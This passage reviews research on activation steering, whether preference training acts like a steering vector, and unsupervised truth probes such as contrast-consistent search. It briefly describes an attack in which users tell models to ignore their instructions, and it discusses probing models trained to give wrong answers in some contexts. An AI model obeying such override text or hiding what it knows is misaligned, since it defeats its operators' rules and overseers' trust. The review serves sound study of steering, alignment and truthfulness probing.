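The datasets where steering worked well had two things in common. First, the differences from individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. Averaging can hide whether they do. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to the steering vector (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3), but the cosine similarity between each difference and the vector is 0.98 in the first set and 0.32 in the second. Second, the positive and negative hidden states were separated along the steering direction. They formed two tight clusters in the most steerable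 datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from three families and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as how quickly the average gap widens as λ increases, and separation as a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖s‖² / (total variance of the positive hidden states + total variance of the negative ones)

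The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. Agreement among the differences correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered the ratio's correlation only to 0.74. A developer can compute both measures before steering, and a low value of either is a good reason to expect steering to work poorly.

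A high value is less reassuring, because both measures are high whenever the differences are consistent, whether the consistent feature is the concept or a confound. In the earlier example, where every difference was (1, 2), the differences agreed perfectly even though most of the vector came from the answer letter. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested artificial data in which they knew the true concept direction, and there the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the average recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). But the other features in that data were random noise, so no confound always accompanied the concept. Their tests on real models also used only multiple-choice questions, where an effect on the answer letter can be mistaken for steering the concept.

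Too little data is unlikely to explain the failures that Braun and colleagues saw, because vectors built from that many questions barely change when the sample does. Confounds could explain some of them. For example, a vector that only favoured the letter A would move the gap the wrong way on half of a test set in which A and B match the behaviour equally often. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, Braun favours another explanation, that many behaviours have no single straight direction in the space of hidden states. If the later layers were linear, a given vector would change the gap between A and B by the same amount on every question. The effects vary, so those layers respond differently in different contexts, but this alone doesn't establish how the model represents the behaviour.

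### Choosing the strength

A steering vector gives a direction without a stopping point, and fixing its length doesn't help, because λ can still be any number.

Too large a λ damages the text. Later layers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before they use it, so a large addition shrinks everything else in it.

| Strength λ | Share of the hidden state's squared length that comes from the steering vector | Cosine similarity with the original hidden state |
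|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.20 |

At a strength of 50, almost no information about the prompt remains after the rescaling. The model might then mention apple trees in every sentence without answering the question. This is the same kind of degenerate solution as the answer with 81 headings.

Developers therefore need an outside measure of quality as an anchor. Xenos and colleagues set the strength in proportion to the length of each token's hidden state. On their personality and emotion tests, they reported the strongest effect that kept both fluency and relevance above 85%. On AxBench, an AI judge gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which discourages strengthening the concept at the expense of fluency because the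 score is zero if any rating is zero. For example, an answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed the benchmark's procedure of choosing the best strength for each concept on five instructions and testing it on five others. This gives a sensible average strength, but it may still be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

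### Moving hidden states to a target

CAA adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as one of CAA's main limitations, because the strength setting then does not determine how the steered model behaves. The paper proposes setting the hidden state's component along the difference vector to a chosen value, which in this report's terms replaces a contrast with a target. A value of 0 gives the level of an average negative example, and 1 gives that of an average positive one.

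The Linear-AcT method steers activations toward a distribution of values instead of a single value. For each entry of the hidden state, it fits a linear function that maps the distribution of negative examples onto that of positive ones. Suppose an entry has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across the negative examples, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the positive ones. A value p then moves to 6 + 0.5(p − 2).

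| Starting position | After adding the average difference | After moving to the target value | After mapping the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The last row gives a hidden state that already shows the behaviour. Addition pushes it far beyond any normal positive example, while moving it to a target value leaves it where it is. Mapping the distribution also overshoots, though by less, because its formula is meant for states that start out negative. If the two groups had the same spread, mapping would be identical to adding the average difference.

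A fixed target erases potentially useful differences between prompts. It also retains the confounds in the average difference. If the vector mostly encodes the answer letter, the method will set that encoding to a precise value.

Erasing a concept is another edit with a definite end point. A later EleutherAI post derives a formula that shifts positive and negative examples along the average difference until both groups have the same average. No linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess at telling the groups apart. The formula can only be applied when each example's group is known, which is true of labelled data but not of text the model is still writing.

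Tests by Xenos and colleagues show no clear advantage to matching a distribution. The researchers steered three models towards personality traits and emotions and scored the results from 0 to 100. Linear-AcT changed several layers, while CAA changed one.

| | Personality: CAA | Personality: Linear-AcT | Emotion: CAA | Emotion: Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 82.9 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
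| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 | 81.6 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 51.6 |

Contrastive covariance steering, which still adds a fixed direction at one layer, beat both methods in all six comparisons. In these tests, a cleaner direction helped more than a better-defined end point.

### Steering compared with prompting

A developer could also just prompt the model to behave differently. When AxBench appeared in 2025, prompting beat every method that edits hidden states, although average differences did best on a separate test of detecting concepts. A direction that detects a concept well can evidently be poor at producing it. Wu and colleagues list the original scores alongside newer results, all on a scale from 0 to 2.

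| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
| Average difference | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | – |
| Vector trained to imitate answers with the concept | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.228 |
| Vector trained with a preference loss | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.269 |

The last two rows use vectors of the same form as CAA's, but with directions learned through training. They scored far higher than the average difference, and on the smallest model one of them beat prompting. So adding a vector at one layer can work fairly well on this benchmark, and much of the average difference's poor score comes from its direction. On the two larger models, the best vector reached a little over 80% of the prompting score. The 27-billion-parameter model was tested on fewer concepts and wrote longer answers, so scores are comparable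 only within a column.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without concept labels, to break hidden states down into many directions, most of them inactive at any one time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these directions work better than their benchmark scores suggest. When they chose and named the directions using labelled examples, the directions scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights.

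Prompting doesn't lead on every task. Xenos and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-9B include TruthfulQA, which measures how often answers are both truthful and informative.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| CAA | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

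Prompting wins on AxBench, perhaps because an instruction to mention apple trees is easy to follow. Telling a model to be truthful lowered its score, while both kinds of steering raised it. However, the prompts in this comparison were single short instructions, and the researchers tuned steering separately for each concept, so better prompts might have narrowed the difference.

Steering can also be harder for a user to undo than prompting. Wu and colleagues used either an instruction or a trained vector to stop models from following 20 simple rules, while users told the models to ignore their instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the vector scored 0.734, while the instruction scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. Without this attack, prompting suppressed concepts better, scoring 1.258 compared with 1.031 for steering. The attack worked better on larger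 models, which follow instructions more faithfully, including instructions to disregard earlier ones.

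## Whether preference training is itself a form of steering

Some of the best steering vectors on AxBench are trained with a preference loss. Some researchers argue that preference training itself works by adding a steering vector to the model's hidden states. They start with the case of two one-token answers, where training moves the hidden state along the difference between the tokens' unembeddings, as adding a steering vector would.

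### What one training step does

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, extend this argument to every layer. They start from the loss

−average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y′ | x)]

and show that one step of gradient descent with learning rate η is equivalent to steering with strength η. At the last layer, the steering vector is the average difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. At an earlier layer, each difference is first multiplied by a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer alters the last hidden state.

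The proof covers one-token answers and a loss without DPO's σ function or reference model. Leaving those out doesn't change the direction of the first step, because every pair starts with g equal to g_ref and therefore has the same weight. Later, DPO gives less weight to pairs whose gaps have already widened.

A bigger simplification is that the step adds the same average vector to the hidden states for every prompt, whereas real training changes weights, which can shift the hidden states differently for each prompt. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant vector, the bias. For one prompt, the input is (1, 0) and the preference pair pushes the output along (1, 0). For a second prompt, the input is (0, 1) and the push is along (0, 1). A training step on the bias shifts both outputs along (1, 1), as a steering vector would. A step on the matrix shifts the first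 output along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1). These two shifts would be nearly parallel only if the inputs or the pushes were already similar.

Many small steps can also have different side effects from one large one. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, steering with a small vector improves the target behaviour roughly in proportion to the vector's strength, while the harm to unrelated abilities grows with the square of the strength. The harm arises because a large push in one direction changes the logits of unrelated answers more or less at random. They point out that fine-tuning need not have this effect, since it takes small steps on several behaviours and recomputes the direction each time.

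### Near-parallel shifts after DPO

Whether a full training run still resembles steering is an empirical question. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two sets of human preferences about assistants' answers. They gave the original and trained models the same new prompts and measured the shift for each prompt by subtracting one model's final-layer hidden state from the other's. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.96 with the average shift.

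At a cosine similarity of 0.94, about 88% of a shift's squared length lies along the average shift. The rest seems to be spread over many directions, because the second strongest direction was less than a tenth as strong as the first. This concentration was strongest in layers 22 to 30, near the end of the network.

Raina and colleagues also tested whether shifting the model's hidden states in one direction could reproduce the effect of DPO. Adding the vector to the original model's hidden states at up to moderate strength raised an AI judge's ratings and made the text less toxic. At higher strengths, the answers drifted away from the reference texts. Subtracting the vector from the trained model's hidden states steadily reversed the effects of DPO, and at full strength the model behaved almost like the original.

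The two tests may not have used the same vector. The paper describes the first test's vector as the difference between two tokens' unembeddings and the second's as an average over the dataset, and it doesn't report the angle between them. It also doesn't include a comparison with a model trained to imitate the preferred answers, so the experiment cannot show whether near-parallel shifts are specific to preference losses or common to fine-tuning.

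### Behaviour and belief

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to behave as if it held certain values, without believing in them. But they measured hidden states and outputs, neither of which is enough to determine what the model believes. A model might represent its judgement that a request is harmful along a single direction, so a real change in that judgement could also shift the hidden states along one direction.

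The subtraction test has a similar limitation. The final hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so restoring it would restore the original behaviour however much training had changed the earlier layers. A better test would check whether the model's stated values stay consistent when someone rewords the question or poses a hypothetical. Raina and colleagues suggest work of this kind as a next step.

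Alignment can be shallow in another sense, if it depends mainly on how an answer begins. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses training on refusals and derives conditions under which the later tokens contribute little to the gradient throughout training. The result holds for imitation as well as DPO, so this kind of shallowness doesn't come from comparing answers. This shallowness might also help explain the near-parallel shifts. Raina and colleagues recorded hidden states for the prompts, before the model had written anything, so a common shift there could partly reflect a common way of opening an answer.

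### One token pair or many

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) object in *MetaSteer* that the mathematics gives a fixed direction only for a fixed pair of tokens. In the earlier three-token example, preferring No to Never pushes the hidden state along (1, 1), while preferring Yes to No pushes it along (3, −1), about 63 degrees away. A dataset contains many such pairs, so claiming that they share one direction requires a further approximation.

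For longer answers, the formula is exact at the first token where the two answers differ, because the model predicts both versions of that token from the same hidden state. After that token, the hidden states differ, so the softmax totals no longer cancel.

This objection means that the formula alone cannot explain the measurements on Llama-2-7B, though it doesn't contradict them. The shifts may have been nearly parallel because both datasets reward the same broad style of helpful and harmless answer. A dataset that rewards many different behaviours might produce more varied shifts.

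In MetaSteer, an example of such training, Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small LoRA add-ons to the attention layers, which move information between token positions. Each prompt named a concept, which the preferred answer expressed and the rejected one did not. The larger of their two training sets had 164,845 pairs covering 15,771 concepts. On AxBench, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.55, compared with 1.32 for prompting. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 1.52 and 1.24.

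A single fixed vector could not by itself favour apple trees on one prompt and anger on the next. It might still produce part of the effect by making the model more responsive to whatever concept is named in the prompt. Jafari and colleagues report no comparison with a single vector trained on the same pairs, so they don't rule this out.

The MetaSteer paper compares its shifts with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts on six models. For each concept, it measures the cosine similarity between a CAA vector and the average change in the last layer's hidden state when the prompt named the concept. Agreement was highest for broad changes, such as answering in Korean or using a particular format, and lowest for changes that depend more on the content, such as contrasting two viewpoints.

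This comparison is only indirect evidence about DPO. It measures the effect of naming a concept in the prompt, whereas Raina and colleagues measured how a model differed before and after training. It also averages over prompts, which hides any variation between them. As Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, a low similarity rules out only the CAA vector, so some other fixed direction might fit better.

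### Training a vector in both directions

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, use the connection to build better steering vectors. They were dissatisfied that CAA relies on the hidden state at the answer letter. In one example, a user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secretly. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the answer "(A)", which meant keeping it, and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector. The model still recommended honesty. The hidden state at "(A)" was evidently a poor predictor of what the model would write next.

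Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), keeps the model's weights frozen and trains only the vector v. Let G(u) be the gap between an answer that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite, when the model runs with a vector u added at one layer. The loss is

−log σ(dβ(G(dv) − G(0)))

where d is +1 or −1, chosen at random at each step. With d = +1, training rewards v for widening the gap when added. With d = −1, it rewards v for narrowing the gap when subtracted. The unsteered model serves as the reference model.

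Training in both directions can change which vector wins, as in this example with β at 1:

| | Change in gap when added | Change in gap when subtracted | Loss from adding only | Average loss over both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | +3 | +1 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Second vector | +2 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The first vector widens the gap whether its sign is positive or negative. It may disrupt the model in a way that makes one answer lose more likelihood than the other. Training in one direction would favor this vector, but training in both directions favors the second vector, whose effect reverses with its sign. But the loss still depends only on gaps, so a vector can score well while making both answers less likely.

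### Why BiPO does poorly on AxBench

Wu and colleagues found that BiPO performed poorly on AxBench's unusual concepts. They suspect that it keeps the model too close to its unsteered behaviour. Suppose an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge starts with a log-probability 60 below that of an ordinary answer. If steering narrows the gap by 40, to 20, and β is 0.1, BiPO's loss falls to 0.02. That leaves little loss for further training to reduce, even though the ordinary answer is still about 500 million times as likely.

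Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), replaces the quantity inside the σ with

w × a(y) − a(y′)

where y is the answer with the concept, y′ is the ordinary answer and a is the average log-probability per token under steering. The weight w is the unsteered model's log-probability for the ordinary answer minus that for the answer with the concept, or 1 if that is larger. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, w is 60. Lowering both averages by 0.1 would then reduce the quantity by 5.9, so the weight acts as a strong anchor on the answer with the concept.

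For the opposite direction, RePS removes any positive component of the hidden state along the vector and trains the model to favour the ordinary answer. It doesn't subtract the vector, because an answer about apple trees, for example, has no obvious opposite.

The AxBench scores below are for vectors added at one layer:

| | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
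|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Imitation of answers with the concept | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

BiPO did worse than simple averaging in three of the four settings, so a preference loss doesn't guarantee a better vector. RePS did best in all four, but imitation alone achieved 80% to 91% of its improvement over averaging. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the vector to make suitable answers likely, which doesn't require a comparison. RePS differs from BiPO in several ways, so we can't tell from these scores how much the reference model contributed to BiPO's worse results.

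### Learning a sparse vector

*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) keeps BiPO's loss but trains the vector in the space of a sparse autoencoder. The vector changes some of the autoencoder's features, and the autoencoder turns the result back into a hidden state. The method also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so a vector of zeros leaves the model unchanged. Training in this space is meant to separate features that an ordinary vector would mix together.

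In the training runs they show, YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. A lower preference loss need not mean better answers, so Bounhar and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B on questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language. These are the average scores when the question named the country or region:

| | Portuguese, three countries | Arabic, four countries or regions |
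|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2% | 21.7% |
| Average difference (CAA) | 42.8% | 21.7% |
| Average difference in sparse space | 39.0% | 21.1% |
| BiPO | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| YaPO | 44.0% | 24.7% |

In the sparse space, the preference loss beat averaging in both languages. In the ordinary space, it helped in Arabic but lowered the score by more than 11 points in Portuguese. YaPO had the best average in both languages, although in Portuguese it was only 1.2 points ahead of CAA, which requires no training.

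## Unlabelled truth probes trained on a statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. Unlike preference losses and steering vectors, which need someone to say which side of each pair is the good one, it needs no labels showing which statement is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find out what a model represents as true when its text is unreliable and people may not know the answer either.

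### How CCS trains a probe

CCS has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the hidden state at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the Yes hidden states from each Yes hidden state, and do the same for the No hidden states. This normalisation should remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No".
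4. Train a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a probability of being true.

If the probe gives the Yes version a probability of p⁺ and the No version p⁻, the loss for that question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it allows the degenerate solution of assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second term, the confidence loss, penalizes that solution.

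| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the confidence loss needs the consistency loss: a probe that labels every statement false would minimize the confidence loss alone. The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, while the confidence loss pushes them apart.

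CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The answer therefore depends only on the difference vector between the two hidden states, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*.

The third and fourth rows have the same loss, so training cannot determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score, though they also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels.

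Burns and colleagues found that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. (They left a sixth model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the datasets.) They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects that the prompt didn't mislead the other five models, so the experiment hardly tested whether CCS is robust. Burns and colleagues also found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, which suggests that the unusual prompt confused UnifiedQA, whether or not the answers in it were wrong.

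### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no feature of a question can be. Let f be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. Its losses are

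consistency: (f + (1 − f) − 1)² = 0

confidence: min(f, 1 − f)² = 0

The second line holds because one of f and 1 − f is always zero. The probe's answer to each question is the average of f and 1 − (1 − f), which is f. So the probe achieves a perfect loss by outputting the feature.

For example, f could be whether the question begins with a vowel:

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Vowel probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
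|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Do cows eat grass? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Can pigs fly? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on all four questions, although the vowel probe gets two of them wrong.

A second theorem covers real probes, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1 and whose loss therefore never reaches zero. It uses a corrected confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², because the original rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. (With the original, a probe that always outputs 0.4 has a total loss of 0.20, and one that always outputs 0.6 has a total loss of 0.40. With the correction, both have 0.20.) The theorem shows that any probe can be made to match any list of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with the list, both of its outputs are replaced with one minus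 their value. If outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, the consistency loss stays at 0.01 and the corrected confidence loss at 0.04, but the averaged prediction moves from 0.75 to 0.25. Since each question can be flipped separately, more pairs of the same kind would not rule out any list of answers, just as more comparisons within two separate groups cannot rank one group against the other.

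Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. For example, if a model's hidden states don't encode whether a question begins with a vowel, no probe will learn it. CCS could still find truth in practice if training happened to favour that feature.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained 50 CCS probes per setting, each from different random starting weights. They also tried two standard methods on the difference vectors: taking the top principal component and sorting the vectors into two clusters.

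In the first experiment, the questions asked whether a film review was positive or negative. All three methods did well on the ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, about 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and the other two methods also mostly tracked it. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the review's sentiment.

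The second experiment inserted a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of what Alice believes, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. An instruction-tuned T5 model showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

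A third experiment asked for the topic of a text from DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, without giving Alice's opinion of that text. The prompt first showed examples in which Alice's dislike of capitalism led her to answer wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer on companies but remained accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly still gave the right answer.

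Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated these experiments on newer models with mixed results. Random words were just as disruptive, with CCS's accuracy averaging 53% on Mistral-7B. Alice's stated opinion lowered its accuracy on the reviews to 56%, but only a few of the probes on that model predicted her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the DBpedia result on any of three models. So irrelevant text easily disrupts CCS, but the kind of text that does so and the size of the effect depend on the model.

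### What normalisation removes

It may seem odd that "Banana" could mislead CCS at all. The word appears in both versions of a question, so it should cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, and a combination need not cancel. Suppose three entries of the hidden state record whether the answer is Yes, whether the prompt ends in "Banana", and the product of those two:

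| Entry | Banana, Yes | Banana, No | Shed, Yes | Shed, No | Effect of normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is Yes | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Becomes 0 everywhere |
| Ends in "Banana" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | None |
| Product of the two | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | None |

Normalisation removes the first entry because it has the same value in every Yes version. The second entry remains after normalisation, but it cancels because it is equal within each pair. The third entry averages zero over the Yes versions and over the No versions, so subtracting the averages does not change it. It also has opposite signs within each pair, so a probe that reads it satisfies the CCS loss and sorts the questions by their last word.

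Truth has the same structure. A version is true when its answer matches the correct one, so truth is the product of "the answer is Yes" and "the correct answer is Yes". Any normalisation that removed every such product would also remove truth.

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation to remove only the distracting features. The method averages the two hidden states in each pair, which cancels truth and the answer word but keeps whatever the versions share, such as "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups the questions by these averages, and the method normalises the Yes and No versions separately within each group. In the "Banana" group, the product of the answer word and "Banana" is 1 for every Yes version and −1 for every No version, so subtracting each version's group average reduces it to zero. Truth still varies between questions in the group, so the subtraction doesn't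 remove it.

| Accuracy on Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Top component | Top component with cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Factual claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Factual claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

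The method recovers more than half of the performance lost to the random words. It doesn't improve the results in the last two rows, which differ in whether the prompt attributes the answers to a careful professor. All the questions in a row have the same prompt, so there is no distracting difference to group them by.

Normalisation can also weaken the truth signal. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without equal numbers of each correct answer, which the datasets used by Burns and colleagues had. Suppose truth is encoded as 1 or −1 and the correct answer is Yes for 90% of questions. The Yes versions then average 0.8, and subtracting this leaves 0.2 for the true ones and −1.8 for the false ones. The variance drops from 1 in a balanced dataset to 0.36, which makes it easier for some other feature to stand out. Balancing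 the dataset would avoid this, but it requires the labels that CCS was supposed to do without. The same arithmetic applies inside each group in cluster normalisation. If every question ending in "Banana" had the answer Yes, the method would remove truth from that group along with the distraction.

### How much the loss contributes

*Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, a 2023 post by Scott Emmons, argues that most of the credit for CCS's accuracy belongs to the pairs. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the top principal component of the difference vectors scored 70.1% with no special loss, only about a point behind CCS. Fry and colleagues found much the same on five datasets:

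| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Top principal component | 73.1% |
| Midpoint-displacement loss | 75.6% |
| Probe trained with labels | 86.7% |

The paper introduces the midpoint-displacement loss, which rewards a large distance between the two scores in a pair and penalises a midpoint far from zero. Its lead over CCS is not quite fair, because the balance between these two terms was chosen using labels. The random directions are more informative, since they reached almost 64% without any training.

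Fry and colleagues also advise against reading CCS's outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, CCS gave confident outputs on UnifiedQA's encoder (the half of the network that reads the prompt), but its accuracy was 52.3%. On the decoder (the half that writes the answer), its outputs clustered around 0.5, but its accuracy was 97.8%.

Emmons adds that the top component is less different from CCS than it looks. If s⁺ and s⁻ are a pair's scores along some direction, the top component maximises the average of

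(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2s⁺s⁻

The two squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and the last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So the similar accuracies show that CCS's particular loss isn't necessary, but they don't show that consistency is unnecessary.

The two objectives can come apart. Scores of 1 and −1 have a squared difference of 4, and so do scores of 2 and 0, but only the first pair is consistent. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, keep just the last term and look for the direction in which s⁺s⁻ is most negative on average. Unlike CCS, this has an exact solution that doesn't depend on random starting weights. They compared the methods on nine datasets with Llama-2-7B. At the answer token, all three were nearly identical on the datasets below, but the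 results changed when they used the hidden state at the full stop after the answer:

| Accuracy at the full stop | CCS (median) | Top principal component | Most negative product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Locations of cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

Emmons's conclusion therefore holds for the original experiments but not in general. On these three datasets, probes based on contrast pairs alone performed at about chance, and adding a measure of consistency made them accurate.

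### Why the most prominent feature wins

Schouten and Bloem also removed each part of the CCS loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy averaged 95.6% with both terms, 93.8% with only the confidence loss and 65.4% with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss appears to do more than stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. When they prevented that in another way, by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector so that it could not shrink to zero and removing directions in which the hidden states don't vary, accuracy with only the consistency loss still ranged from 58% to 74%.

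Their explanation is that a probe of fixed length can give confident outputs only along a direction in which the hidden states vary a lot. Along a direction with little variation, every output is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to about one whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss therefore favours the directions with the most variation. This explains why CCS can find truth in carefully built pairs, where truth often stands out, and why it can fail when an unrelated feature, such as the word "Banana", stands out more.

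A probe can pick up a feature other than truth even when nobody has planted a distraction. COPA is a dataset of everyday reasoning questions, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on it at the answer token. Schouten and Bloem's top-ranked direction reached 53%. When they looked at the examples with the most extreme scores, they found that this direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. Their second-ranked direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy.

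Their method does give some warning when the pairs don't isolate a single feature. It scores directions by how strongly the two sides of the pairs oppose each other, and when the pairs do isolate one feature, one direction scores far higher than the rest. On COPA two directions stood out, and the scores were even closer together on other datasets where CCS was unreliable. A developer can see this without labels, but identifying which direction represented truth required a set of correct answers and a person to read examples.

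### Truth and other people's beliefs

The best evidence for unlabelled probes comes from models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose, found that probes on the middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalised well from contexts where the model answered truthfully to contexts where it did not. So the hidden states can encode the right answer even when the model's output is wrong, and an unlabelled method can sometimes find it. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this but had not tested it on a model trained to mislead.

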